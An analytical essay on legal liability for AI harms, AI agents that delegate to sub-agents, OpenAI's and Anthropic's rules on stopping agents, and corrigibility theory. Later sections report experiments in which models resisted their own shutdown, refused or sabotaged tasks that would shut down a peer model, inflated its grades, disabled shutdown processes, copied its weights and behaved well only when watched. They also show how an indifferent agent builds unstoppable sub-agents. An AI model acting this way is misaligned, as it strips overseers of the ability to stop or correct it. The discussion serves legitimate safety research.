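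The statement does not bind any court, though Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports that English judges have adopted the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts. The drafters had little case law on AI, and found no sign that an English court had applied negligence to a harm caused by an AI failure. Lavy told the Law Gazette that they had deliberately avoided saying what the law should be. The statement is therefore best read as a prediction by well-placed lawyers. They also had some incentive to find English law ready for AI. Vos (2026), in *John Lehane Memorial Lecture*, argued that commercial parties will choose legal systems where liability is clear.

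The statement defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous". According to *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* by Whittaker, one of the eight experts, the statement covers only unintended harm and excludes issues arising from public authorities' use of AI. Its main example of a non-delegable duty nevertheless involves a public hospital, presumably because a patient's claim for negligent treatment belongs to private law.

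### Why nobody is vicariously liable for software

An AI system is not a legal person in English law, so it cannot owe a duty or commit a tort. Because vicarious liability requires a tort by someone else, a claim based on the AI's own actions fails before a court reaches the two-stage test. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that an employer can still be vicariously liable for a person who misuses AI. If a nurse carelessly enters the wrong patient's test results and the software recommends a harmful drug, the hospital is vicariously liable for the nurse's tort.

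An awkward consequence is that a hospital is vicariously liable if a radiologist it employs carelessly overlooks a tumour, but not if it replaces the radiologist with software that overlooks the same tumour.

### The hospital and the developer

A non-delegable duty avoids this obstacle because the patient sues for the hospital's own wrong. The Taskforce's consultation draft did not mention such duties. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) describes the discussion of them as entirely new in the final version.

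In the Taskforce's example, an NHS trust, a public body that runs hospitals, buys a diagnostic tool from a developer and uses it on patients. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the trust cannot defend itself by blaming the developer. Mandagere (2026) explains in *You could be liable for not using AI* that this is because diagnosis is an integral part of the healthcare the trust has assumed responsibility to provide. This reasoning follows the five features in *Woodland*.

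Suppose the tool reads chest scans and reports a patient's lung tumour as scar tissue because the developer carelessly trained it on mislabelled images. She starts treatment a year late. The trust had checked the tool's test results and trained its staff, so she would struggle to show that the trust itself was negligent, but she can still sue it for breach of its non-delegable duty. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* confirms that, on the Taskforce's view, a trust could be liable even if it had taken all reasonable steps to keep its patients safe. The patient still has to prove causation, and if the tumour was already untreatable when the tool missed it, the late diagnosis may not have caused any harm that a court can compensate.

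The trust can then try to recover some of the money from the developer under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. The Act lets a person who is liable for damage claim a contribution from anyone else liable for the same damage, and the court decides what share is fair. If the patient's damages are £400,000 and the court holds the developer three-quarters responsible, the trust gets back £300,000.

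To succeed, the trust has to show that the patient could have sued the developer herself. The Taskforce thought the developer of a specialised tool may owe patients a duty if it knew or should have known that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would find hard to detect. The developer of the general-purpose model behind the tool is less likely to owe one, because it could not easily foresee every use of its model.

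A contract may give the trust an easier route. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) advises healthcare providers to obtain robust indemnities when they buy such tools. But Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *What's new in the UKJT's final legal statement on civil liability*, warn that a contract's terms may limit or exclude the contribution claim. If the contract caps the developer's total liability to the trust at £100,000, the trust may have to bear the other £300,000. The patient still receives her full award, as Lord Blackburn would have expected.

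### Whose carelessness counts?

The patient's claim was fairly easy because somebody at the developer had been careless. Suppose instead that the developer used good data and tested the tool thoroughly, the trust chose it sensibly, and the staff followed the instructions, but the tool still misses the tumour for reasons nobody could have been expected to predict. The trust's duty is only to ensure that care is taken, and every person involved took care.

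Lawyers' accounts of the statement do not settle this case. A&O Shearman's account makes the trust liable for a fault in the tool, but a tool can be faulty even if its makers were careful. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin describe the duty as making the delegator liable for the delegate's negligence, which would leave the patient with nothing. Clyde & Co consider a clinician who reasonably relied on a wrong output, and expect the defendant to argue that there was no breach. The patient might then have to pursue the developer or supplier, but a careful developer could make the same argument. Lavy acknowledged that people had asked during the consultation about a "liability gap" where harm results from a reasonable decision to use AI.

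A court could first look more closely for human carelessness. Nobody writes out the rules that a machine-learning system follows, so the Taskforce suggested examining the data its developers gave it and how they tested its outputs. A court could also ask whether it was reasonable to use AI for the task at all. These inquiries will uncover a good deal of carelessness that is not obvious from the failure itself. But the Taskforce accepted that a negligence claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found it difficult to predict that the system would fail in that way.

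Even a careless developer may not count as the trust's delegate. In *Davie v New Merton Board Mills* (1959), a piece of metal flew off a badly made tool and injured a worker's eye. The manufacturer had been negligent, but the employer had bought the tool from a reputable supplier. The House of Lords held that the employer was not liable, because buying a tool did not make its manufacturer the employer's delegate. Parliament reversed this for employees in 1969, but not for patients. A trust could therefore argue that it had merely bought a tool and that its own staff made the diagnosis.

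The best reply is that software that reads a scan and reports a finding does part of the diagnosis, much as the outside laboratories did in the Irish smear-test case. The Taskforce's example seems to depend on it. The reply is more convincing when the software reports directly to the patient's doctor than when it highlights areas for a radiologist to look at.

### Inferring carelessness from a malfunction

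Courts could also treat the failure itself as evidence of carelessness. Ramakrishnan, an American legal scholar, gives a qualified defence of applying negligence law to foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which many AI products run. He proposes a malfunction doctrine within negligence, like the one that already exists in American product liability law. Under the existing doctrine, a court can infer a defect from the way a product failed, even when nobody can identify the faulty part, if such products do not ordinarily fail that way without a defect. With a negligence version, the patient would presumably not have to find the mistake in the training data.

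The presumption of negligence in *Maloney* worked in a similar way. English courts can already give a claimant more limited help by viewing her evidence generously and the defendant's critically if the defendant's breach of duty has made her case harder to prove. Mandagere reports the Taskforce's suggestion that this might apply when a developer failed to record inputs it should have recorded.

An inference of this kind is most useful when the patient cannot find out what happened. It helps her less once the developer discloses records showing exemplary testing, and if the court accepts that evidence, she loses. It is also hard to tell when a diagnostic tool has malfunctioned. A burst brake hose has plainly failed, but a tool that misses one tumour in fifty may be performing as its developer said it would.

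### Judging the software as if it were a radiologist

A court could instead ask whether a competent radiologist would have reported the tumour. If so, the trust would be in breach, however carefully people had built and chosen the software. Ryan Abbott, another expert the drafters consulted, argued in *The Reasonable Computer* (2018) that the law should sometimes judge a computer's acts by the negligence standard it applies to people, instead of examining the computer's design.

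This approach suits non-delegable duties better than vicarious liability. The trust owes the duty, so the software does not have to owe the patient one. Lord Browne-Wilkinson did not require a hospital's staff member to owe the patient a duty either, and the joint judgment in *AA* did not make negligence depend on the delegate's state of mind. Neither authority concerned a machine, and a person who happens to owe no duty differs from a thing that cannot owe one. But the patient would be in the same position whether a person or a program read her scan, and it is hard to see why the trust's choice between them should deprive her of a claim.

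The approach need not discourage hospitals from using better tools. Suppose that, for every 1,000 patients with tumours, a hospital's radiologists carelessly miss 20. The hospital buys software that misses only five tumours a careful radiologist would have seen. It now has to pay five patients instead of 20, even though nobody was careless in those five cases.

The standard may change, however. The Taskforce also thought that a radiologist could be negligent for failing to use an AI system that is highly effective at finding tumours. Once all competent radiologists use such a system, what a competent radiologist would have reported depends partly on what the software would have reported. A court would then have to compare the trust's tool with other tools, or with what the same tool normally does.

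### A duty of result for defective software

Under strict product liability, the patient would not have to prove carelessness, because liability depends on whether the product was defective. In English law this liability comes from the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which the Taskforce thought unlikely to cover AI unless the AI is part of a physical product. Clyde & Co suggest that radiology equipment with built-in AI might qualify, but that a chatbot used by a clinician probably would not. The patient's claim could therefore depend on whether the hospital bought the diagnostic software as part of a scanner or subscribed to it online, even if the software would have misread her scan in the same way.

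The European Union's new Product Liability Directive does cover software, and the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, intends to review the English position. For now, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), "the risk of harm lies where it falls" when there is no fault and the Act does not apply. This means that the patient bears the harm in the hospital example.

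For a duty like the trust's, the best of these answers is probably to judge the software's output by a professional standard, because this protects the patient without making the trust guarantee a correct diagnosis. No English court has adopted this approach, and the accounts of the statement do not attribute it to the Taskforce. A malfunction doctrine would be a smaller change, so it would be easier for a court to make.

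### When the software chooses for itself

A diagnostic tool only reports what it finds, but other AI systems send messages, spend money or change files without asking anyone. A developer might argue that such a system's decision was an intervening act, like the burglar's decision to use someone else's ladder.

The Taskforce distinguished misuse by criminals from the AI's own acts. A knife manufacturer is not generally liable for a stabbing, and an AI developer is similarly unlikely to be liable when a criminal misuses its system, unless the system was obviously dangerous or the developer should have prevented the misuse. When the system acts autonomously, the Taskforce thought it "highly likely" that the developer or deployer would be liable, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Mandagere reports a comparison with children, whose limited autonomy does not usually break the chain of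 causation even when they act deliberately. A developer can therefore be liable even if nobody could have predicted exactly what the system did.

Under the comparison with children, the developer can't blame the software, but somebody must still have owed the victim a duty and breached it. According to A&O Shearman, the Taskforce also acknowledged that courts may struggle to impose liability for highly autonomous systems without developing tort law.

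### Borrowing from American agency law

American agency law governs people, called agents, who act on behalf of others, called principals. It does not treat software as an agent. The Restatement (Third) of Agency describes computer programs as instrumentalities of the people who use them. Some scholars nevertheless want to apply parts of agency law to AI systems by analogy.

Anat Lior, an American law professor, made the comparison with respondeat superior in a 2020 article, *AI Entities as AI Agents*. She would treat the AI system as the agent and the person or company using it as the principal, who would be strictly liable for harm the system causes. In *Holding AI Accountable* (2024), she considers the objection that existing tort doctrines do not fit AI because a developer often cannot tell how its system reached a harmful decision. Her analogy avoids much of that problem, since an employer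 does not escape liability by proving it could not have predicted its employee's mistake.

The analogy to respondeat superior shows clearly who pays, but less clearly which harms they pay for, because the ordinary doctrine also requires the employee to have committed a tort. If Lior's principal must pay for any harm the AI system causes, its liability is wider than an employer's and close to a duty of result. If it must pay only when a human doing the same thing would have been negligent, courts again need a standard for judging the software.

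In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, the computer scientist Mark Riedl and the law professor Deven Desai use agency law differently, treating its rules about authority and loyalty as guidance for designing AI agents and leaving responsibility with human beings. Suppose a user tells a shopping agent to spend no more than £300 on a flight, and it buys one for £900. Under ordinary agency law, the user would have to pay the airline if her own words or conduct had led the airline reasonably to believe that the agent had authority to spend that much. On this model, a principal is responsible for transactions within the agent's actual or apparent authority, which helps the airline more than it would help a pedestrian knocked down by a delivery robot.

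Noam Kolt, another legal scholar, is more doubtful that the usual ways of controlling a human agent will work for AI. In *Governing AI Agents*, he uses agency law to identify what can go wrong when an agent knows more than its principal, has wide discretion and may not be loyal. A principal normally relies on incentives and monitoring, but a person cannot easily monitor a system that acts at superhuman speed and scale. If another AI system does the monitoring, it may have the same faults. Kolt gives the example of an AI agent that runs an online business profitably through ethically dubious practices, because profit is easier to measure than good conduct. He argues for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents visible and to assign liability for them, but he is more precise about what a principal must control than about what it must pay for. He also asks when an AI agent should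 be allowed to create others.

### Agents that create other agents

In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) address that question by proposing the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, in which an independent registry links every AI agent to a responsible legal person. That person's contracts and instructions are written partly as computer code, and separate software checks each of the agent's actions against them before the action takes effect.

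At common law, a human agent may not pass on her authority without the principal's consent, except for routine acts that need no judgment. The rule protects the principal's choice of whose judgment to rely on. AI agents are not agents in law, so the rule does not govern them, but Blycha and colleagues think its rationale may apply more strongly to them than to human agents. An AI agent can create sub-agents faster and in larger numbers than any principal could review.

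Under their scheme, the principal therefore decides beforehand whether an agent may create others, how many it may create and how far those may delegate in turn. The principal can also limit which models and computers they run on. Each new agent receives a credential that derives from its creator's and limits what it may do, and the registry records it as the creator's child. For example, a retailer might allow a purchasing agent to create five sub-agents, each able to spend £1,000 and none able to create more. If the purchasing agent or a sub-agent tries to create a sixth, the checking software blocks it. If the retailer revokes the purchasing agent's credential, it also revokes the five sub-agents' credentials, because they derive from it.

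Essex was responsible for a swimming teacher whom its contractor had engaged, and here too the principal is responsible for every agent in the chain, including those it never chose. But a court had to decide who was answerable for the teacher, whereas the registry would identify the responsible person before the agent did anything. Blycha and colleagues leave open whether that person should be strictly liable for everything the agents do. They worry that strict liability would deter people from using AI agents at all if they had no practical way to manage or insure the risk.

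The scheme is weakest against an agent that another agent creates without registering it. Banks, airlines and other businesses that deal only with registered agents would turn it away, and the principal could revoke the authority of the agent that made it. Neither step would necessarily stop it from running on a computer where it needed no permission. Even for a registered agent, revoking its authority is not the same as stopping it. Blycha and colleagues recommend that government departments rehearse revocation for each class of agent and measure how long the agents take to stop.

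## A written rule that sub-agents must stop, and how models behave: OpenAI's Model Spec

The registry that Blycha and colleagues propose would control an AI agent from outside, by checking its actions and revoking its authority. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has written a rule for the agent itself. The rule requires an AI system that delegates work to make sure its sub-agents stop when the user asks. This resembles a non-delegable duty, because the system may delegate the work but remains responsible for making sure its sub-agents stop.

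### The text of the rule

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. It ranks instructions by authority, and users and developers cannot override the rules at the highest level, called root. One root rule limits what a model may do on its own. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* date the rule to 12 September 2025 and compare the model to a consultant who has agreed a scope of work with a client.

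The scope sets which sub-goals the assistant may pursue, what it may spend or access, and when it must pause for approval. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a business trip to London. The assistant proposes flights, three hotel nights, airport transfers, a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour limit, and waits for her to agree. It must then keep to the scope even if another action would serve her better. Only the original user or developer can change the terms.

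Every scope must include a shutdown timer. When the time runs out, the assistant stops until the user confirms a new scope. It may not start sub-agents or modify itself without explicit authorisation. If it delegates work, it "must ensure" that every sub-agent and third party, and any sub-agents they use, keep to the same scope and respect later changes, including requests to stop.

This is the wording of 27 October 2025. OpenAI revised the Model Spec again in December 2025 and August 2026. Its summaries of those revisions mention no change to the clause, but both revisions included small edits that the summaries omit.

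### Who has to stop

Suppose the assistant in the London example can use sub-agents. It assigns the flights to one and the hotel to another, and the hotel sub-agent starts a third to compare prices. Then the meeting is cancelled, and the user tells the assistant to stop. The clause covers all three sub-agents, although the assistant did not start the third and may not know it exists. Essex was in a similar position with Ms Burlinson, whom its contractor had engaged. OpenAI sets no limit on the length of the chain, so the clause presumably covers a sub-agent ten levels down.

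The reference to third parties goes further than *Woodland*. Under *Woodland*, a school is not liable for a bus driver or a zoo keeper if it has not put him in charge of the children. OpenAI's clause has no such exception. It covers any third party to whom the assistant has delegated work, which could include another company's AI agent or a human freelancer. It is less clear whether it covers the hotel, which may just be selling a room.

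Because sub-agents work under the same scope as the assistant, the timer applies to them too. A sub-agent that starts 23 hours into the London job has one hour left, and it should stop when that hour is up even if a stop request never reaches it. OpenAI also wants developers to record scopes in a structured form so that the platform can enforce them, which would help if a sub-agent ignored its timer.

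The phrase "same scope" works less well for money because, read literally, it would let each of the three sub-agents spend $4,000. OpenAI also wants every scope to allow no more access than the task needs, so the sensible reading is that the sub-agents share one budget. Blycha and colleagues avoid the problem by giving each new agent its own limit.

The clause is harder to apply to successors. If the assistant passes the London booking to a newer model, that model is doing delegated work and the clause applies. But suppose a company authorises the assistant to help train the model that will replace it next year. The assistant has not delegated a task to the new model, and its own scope will have expired long before anyone wants to stop the successor. The ban on unauthorised self-modification does not cover this case either, because the company authorised the work.

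The stop request also has to reach the sub-agents in a form they will act on. By default, OpenAI gives no authority to instructions that arrive in a tool's output or in another assistant's message. This protects a model from attacks such as a web page with a hidden command to forward the user's emails. But a sub-agent that follows the same rule might ignore a genuine stop request if the first assistant's message reaches it as a tool's output. The October 2025 revision lets a model sometimes treat a tool's output as authoritative when this fits what the user wants. A developer can probably avoid the problem by delivering the request as a message from the user.

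### How strict is "must ensure"?

Suppose the assistant passes on the user's request at once. The flight sub-agent stops, but the hotel sub-agent, which another company runs, carries on and books a room that she cannot cancel. If the assistant has only a duty of own care, it has met that duty, provided it chose the other company's agent sensibly. Under a duty that care be taken, the assistant is in breach if the other company was careless. Under a duty of result, the assistant is in breach even if an unforeseeable network fault kept the request from arriving.

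The Model Spec's wording suggests a duty of result. The Diocese in *AA* had to ensure that its priests took reasonable care, whereas OpenAI's assistant has to ensure that its sub-agents respect the request to stop. If one of them keeps working, the assistant has failed to ensure this, however careful everyone was.

Other parts of the Model Spec suggest something milder. OpenAI tells its models to follow the purpose of an instruction as well as its wording, and to say so when they cannot carry one out. The Model Spec lists delegation to a sub-agent among the side effects the assistant should minimize. Before using a tool, the assistant should consider whether the tool and whoever is behind it are trustworthy. It should also prepare for an abrupt shutdown, for example by backing up data and recording what it has done. The assistant can do all of this itself, and a delegator with a duty of own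 care would do much the same.

It seems reasonable to hold the assistant to a result that depends on other people's software, because the assistant chooses whether to delegate and can refuse to use any agent that it has no reliable way of stopping. Under the stricter reading, the user would lose some convenience, and an assistant that refused such agents would be in breach without fault only when a normally reliable way of stopping an agent failed.

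No court will decide which reading is right, and nobody can claim damages under the clause. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as a target for OpenAI's models, usually set up to three months ahead of how they behave at the time. OpenAI acknowledges that the models people use do not yet fully meet it. The Spec is written mainly for people, including OpenAI's own staff, developers and policymakers.

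The choice between the readings therefore matters most to people who train and test the models. If the duty covers only the assistant's own care, they would check whether it chose suitable sub-agents and passed on the request, but if it covers the result, they would have to check that every sub-agent down the chain had stopped. OpenAI gives them little guidance, because the two worked examples under this rule, the London trip and a code repair, do not involve sub-agents.

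### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a comparable document, *Claude's Constitution*, in January 2026. In it, the company generally prefers good judgment to strict rules, but accepts that clear rules make sense where mistakes would have very serious consequences. Its first priority is that Claude be "broadly safe", which means not undermining appropriate human mechanisms for overseeing AI. Anthropic's example is an authorised person telling an AI system to stop what it is doing. It wants Claude not to undermine that kind of control even when Claude is confident that the person is wrong.

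The definition refers to oversight of AI in general, so it would cover a Claude model that prevented people from switching off a different system. But it only prohibits interference and doesn't require Claude to ensure that other systems stop. If Claude starts a sub-agent with good reason to think it will obey, and the sub-agent later ignores a stop request, Claude has arguably not undermined oversight. On the same facts, OpenAI's assistant would have failed to ensure that its sub-agent stopped. The case would be different if Claude knew from the start that the sub-agent would not obey, because using it would itself weaken human control.

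Anthropic's priority on safety is therefore closer to a duty to take care in one's own conduct. It is also broader than OpenAI's clause in one respect, since it does not depend on delegation. A Claude model must not help a system it works alongside to escape control, even if it gave that system no work.

### Do models let other models be shut down?

A written rule is of limited use if models do not follow it. Several experiments have tested whether a model will do its job when doing so leads humans to shut down another model.

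*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026), presented at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, reports tests of eight models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and three Chinese companies. Each model worked as an assistant at a fictional company. Its task was to grade another AI system, the peer, or to manage files that included the peer's weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. If the model followed its instructions, the company would shut down or delete the peer. Nobody asked the model to protect the peer. It only learned, from a company file or a stored memory, how well the two had worked together.

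All eight models protected the peer at least some of the time. They gave it better marks than it deserved, disabled the process that would have shut it down, or copied its weights to another server. Some behaved properly only when they expected humans to be watching. The models protected even peers that had been uncooperative, though less often than trusted ones.

Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports results from an earlier stage of the research, which covered seven models. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown process for a trusted peer in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights in up to 97%. These rates are among the highest in the study and apply to particular models and tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro also frequently copied the weights when the researchers ran the weight-copying tests in software that companies use to build real agents.

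Claude Haiku 4.5 instead openly refused to do work that would lead to a peer's shutdown, called the shutdown unethical, and argued that the peer should have a chance to appeal. An open refusal is easier to deal with than a secret one, because the user knows she has to give the job to someone else. But a user who needed the other system to stop quickly would still have lost time. Kahn points out that Anthropic says in Claude's constitution that it will try to preserve the weights of retired models. He suggests that this might lead Claude to treat preventing deletion as important, although the constitution does not explicitly tell Claude to preserve itself or its peers.

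Knowing of a peer also changed how models treated their own shutdown. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown process in 1% of trials when alone and in 31% when it knew of a peer. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang found a larger effect in a separate experiment, which gave four models a decision about shutdown under three conditions. The model evaluated itself without knowing of a peer, evaluated itself knowing that a peer existed, or evaluated the peer. When models evaluated themselves, knowing of a peer raised self-preservation from 1% to 43% in GPT-4o and from 2% to 83% in Gemini 3 Flash.

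Yang's other two models were Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3. He sorted the four into those that overrode the shutdown strategically, those that refused on principle, and those that complied fully. Not every model in his experiment resisted, whereas Potter and colleagues found at least some resistance in every model they tested.

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 after adding the clause on sub-agents to its Model Spec, along with another root rule that forbids models to pursue goals nobody has given them. Potter and colleagues still found that GPT-5.2 protected its peers, though nobody had given it that goal. The rules may have had some effect, since nobody knows how GPT-5.2 would have behaved without them. OpenAI warns that training may lag behind the Model Spec and that a model may behave differently in situations unlike those in its training.

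None of these peers was the tested model's sub-agent, however. The model was grading a peer or looking after its files, and had not given it any work. A model that protects a peer might also fail to pass on a stop request to a sub-agent it had started, but these experiments did not test that. Because a sub-agent is doing the model's own task, stopping it might also interrupt work the model is trying to finish, which would give the model an additional reason to resist.

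### What a replication found

*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a 2026 study posted on the online forum LessWrong, repeated some of these experiments with five of the original models. It confirmed in most of the tasks that models protected trusted peers more than distrusted ones. Its results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within ten percentage points of the originals, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than twenty. When Potter and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Flash again with their original set-up, their results also differed from the ones they had published. Google may have altered the model in the meantime. The very high figures for Gemini 3 Flash are therefore a poor guide to how often it would protect peers today.

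The replication also tested whether models are especially loyal to other AI systems. The researchers replaced the peer with a human employee who would lose his job if he got a low score. Across four models, they found no significant difference in how much the models protected humans and AI systems. This makes it less likely that the models were siding with AI systems against people. They may instead have learned too broad an idea of harm from their safety training, which is one of the explanations Potter and colleagues had suggested. Developers need to know the reason to correct the behaviour, though it makes little difference to a user whose sub-agent will not stop.

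Confusion about the instructions does not seem to explain the results either, at least for models from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company. The replication examined the reasoning that Kimi K2.5 wrote before it acted. In 99% of the cases where it misbehaved, it noted that its action conflicted with its instructions and gave a justification. Most transcripts from Kimi K3, a newer model, followed the same pattern. However, another AI model classified the transcripts, and the researchers checked only a sample by hand.

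More reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash protect peers more, but it made GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 protect them less. In the Qwen3.5 family, whose largest model has about 200 times as many parameters as its smallest, larger models generally protected peers less, though not at every step up in size. This is mildly encouraging, since models have been getting more capable.

A test on OLMo-3-7B, a small model with published intermediate versions, was less encouraging. Its combined rate for four kinds of misbehaviour hardly changed over three stages of training, going from 16.3 to 17.5 to 15.1. But by the end, the rate of copying weights had fallen from 9.1 to 2.8, while the rate of behaving well only under observation had risen from 0.7 to 5.0. A developer who measured only the copying would have thought training had solved most of the problem. One small model is weak evidence about larger ones, but the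 result is a reason to test for more than one kind of resistance.

Most of the models in these experiments are no longer their makers' newest. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, although developers could still use it. It has also released several versions since GPT-5.2, including GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. The behaviour also appears in Kimi K3, a newer model, but the rates for GPT-5.2 may not apply to its successors.

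### Do models resist their own shutdown?

An assistant also has to stop when told to. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, examines a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues that he considers the most comprehensive on whether models do. They asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems, requesting each new one after finishing the last. Partway through, they told the model that its next request would trigger its shutdown. They counted the model as resisting if it still managed to answer more problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

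Thorstad does not find this surprising, because the researchers had told the models to finish a task, and a shutdown would have interrupted it. When the researchers instructed the models to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance was still 67% when they explained that the shutdown mattered more than the current task. It fell to 2% only when they told the model that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

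Two researchers at Google DeepMind, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, then made the instructions even clearer. When they told three leading models that they could comply by carrying on and requesting the next problem, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they told the models they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them. Some of the original resistance may therefore have come from uncertainty about what the researchers wanted.

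Kahn reports that a separate Google DeepMind study from March 2026 found that earlier cases of models scheming to avoid shutdown came largely from prompts that stressed how important the assigned goal was. Without such language, the scheming almost vanished. But Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research, told him that her team's prompts did not contain such language. Removing it may therefore make a model accept its own shutdown but still leave it willing to protect a peer.

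### How much the evidence supports

Thorstad gives four reasons for not inferring too much from Schlatter's results. The task involved no serious harm, so it cannot show how a model would behave if its actions threatened a catastrophe. The results also came from a single study of a single task. Most of the resistance that remained after a plain instruction came from Grok 4, which researchers already regarded as unusually risky. And clearer instructions removed the resistance in the DeepMind tests.

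These are good reasons to doubt the conclusion Thorstad is attacking, that future systems will probably resist shutdown even when they are about to cause an existential catastrophe. They count for less against the more modest claim that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, and that some future ones will too unless developers intervene substantially. Thorstad does not expect his opponents' critics to dispute that claim. It is enough to make OpenAI's clause worth having, because a user can have good reason to stop a sub-agent when no catastrophe is in prospect, for example to avoid paying for a hotel room.

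His point about Grok 4 also depends on the instruction. Before the researchers told the models to comply, o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4 did. OpenAI retired GPT-5 from ChatGPT in February 2026 and scheduled o3's retirement for that August, so the exact rates are mainly of historical interest. The effect of a plain instruction still matters to anyone designing a system of agents.

In such a system, a clear instruction may be hard to deliver. Schlatter's team gave instructions directly to the model they wanted to stop. In the London example, the user speaks only to the first assistant, and the price-comparison sub-agent gets its instructions from the hotel sub-agent. If the hotel sub-agent told it to find the cheapest room but not how and when to stop, the price-comparison sub-agent is in much the same position as o3 before anyone told it to comply.

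## Mathematical requirements on agents that create agents

A stop instruction may never reach the last sub-agent in a chain. Some researchers have therefore looked for goals that would lead an agent to create only agents that people can stop, even if nobody tells it to. They study simplified mathematical agents that always choose the action with the best expected score, so they can prove what such agents would do.

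### Five conditions

The search began with Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*. They call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it, for example by switching it off. Almost any agent that maximises a score has a reason to resist this, because it can usually score more if it keeps running. They imagined an agent with a shutdown button and set five conditions for its utility function, the rule that scores each outcome:

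1. The agent has an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to stop people from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to press it.
4. It has an incentive to build sub-agents and successors only to the extent that they obey shutdown commands too.
5. In all other respects it pursues its normal task.

The fourth condition reads like a duty of result, since meeting it depends on whether the new agents obey, not on how careful their creator was. But Soares and colleagues did not want an agent to spread shutdown behaviour "at all costs", because it might then waste resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down. They left open how much time and effort it should spend on this. If the agent may stop checking at some reasonable point, its duty is closer to a duty to take care itself.

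They also doubted that penalising the agent for every unstoppable agent it builds would solve the problem. An agent that gains from building them would still have a reason to look for one that the penalty's definition doesn't cover.

### Why an indifferent agent builds things that won't stop

Adjusting the score for shutting down to meet condition 2 can violate condition 3, and vice versa. If shutting down scores too low, the agent will try to keep people away from the button. If it scores too high, the agent will try to get itself switched off, perhaps by doing something alarming. Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's four authors, had proposed making the agent indifferent to whether the button is pressed. When someone presses it, a correction makes the agent's expected score the same as if nobody had.

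Let U_N be the score for the normal task and U_S the score for shutting down properly. For a first action a, the correction is

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a],

where E stands for the expected value. The agent then has nothing to gain from changing the chance that someone presses the button, and it shuts down when someone does.

Suppose the agent is writing software to control construction machinery. It can include a stop function, which takes slightly longer, or leave it out. With invented numbers, its scores might be:

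| | Machinery that stops | Machinery that does not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Task score if nobody presses the button | 99 | 100 |
| Shutdown score if someone presses it | 0 | −1,000,000 |
| Correction | 99 | 1,000,100 |
| Total if someone presses it | 99 | 100 |

The agent leaves out the stop function because the correction cancels out the whole penalty. Soares and colleagues proved that it would do this however small the gain and however large the penalty. If someone pressed the button, the agent would shut down as required, but its machinery would keep running. The agent does not prefer unstoppable machinery for its own sake, and would include the stop function if that took fewer resources, but it will not give up anything to include it.

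The fourth and fifth conditions conflict, so better numbers would not help. An agent that behaves exactly like a task-maximiser until someone presses the button will always take the extra point. Any solution has to let the agent give up some task performance to keep the agents it creates stoppable.

Indifference also fails the third condition. Suppose the agent scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so it expects 5. It can build an arm that presses the agent's button on tails. The correction gives the agent the score it would expect if the button stayed unpressed, which happens only on heads once the arm is in place. The agent therefore expects 10 instead of 5 if it builds the arm, so it builds it.

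### A sign error

Another approach is to make the agent uncertain about what people want, so that a stop request gives it useful information. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed in 2017 that such an agent can have a reason to obey without any special shutdown code. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objected that this depends on programmers describing the agent's uncertainty correctly. (CIRL is a framework in which an AI system tries to maximise a person's reward without knowing exactly what it is.)

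In Carey's game, the system chooses between a safe action, which is worth 1 to the human, and a risky action, which is worth 2 − 52θ. The value of θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the human knows which, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. But in 10% of cases the programmers have made a sign error, and the system calculates 2 + 52θ instead. It then expects the risky action to be worth either 2 or 54, and takes it whatever the human recommends.

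The sign error coincides with θ = 1 in 5% of cases. The human loses 50 in each of them, which lowers the game's expected value by 2.5. Even if the human gained the maximum of 2 in every other case, those cases would add only 1.9, so the human would do better not to switch the system on.

Giving the human a shutdown command does not help. Shutting down yields 0, and the faulty system expects at least 2 from continuing, so it ignores the command. Learning more about θ would not change its decision, because it prefers to continue at either value.

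Carey then hard-coded the system to obey. The human can now recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the system takes the risky path. This yields 1 in the 90% of cases where the system works and 0 in the rest, for an expected value of 0.9. But if the faulty system can reach its goal by a route on which it never receives the shutdown command, it takes that route, and the human again faces an expected loss.

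Under a simple form of indifference, the system stayed where the human could stop it if the detour left it slightly worse off, but took the detour for even a slight gain, such as from reusing the button's hardware. Carey noted that the detour could also represent the system removing the parts of itself that carry out a shutdown. This form of indifference therefore does not preserve shutdown in sub-agents either, and a hard-coded rule applies only to the program that contains it.

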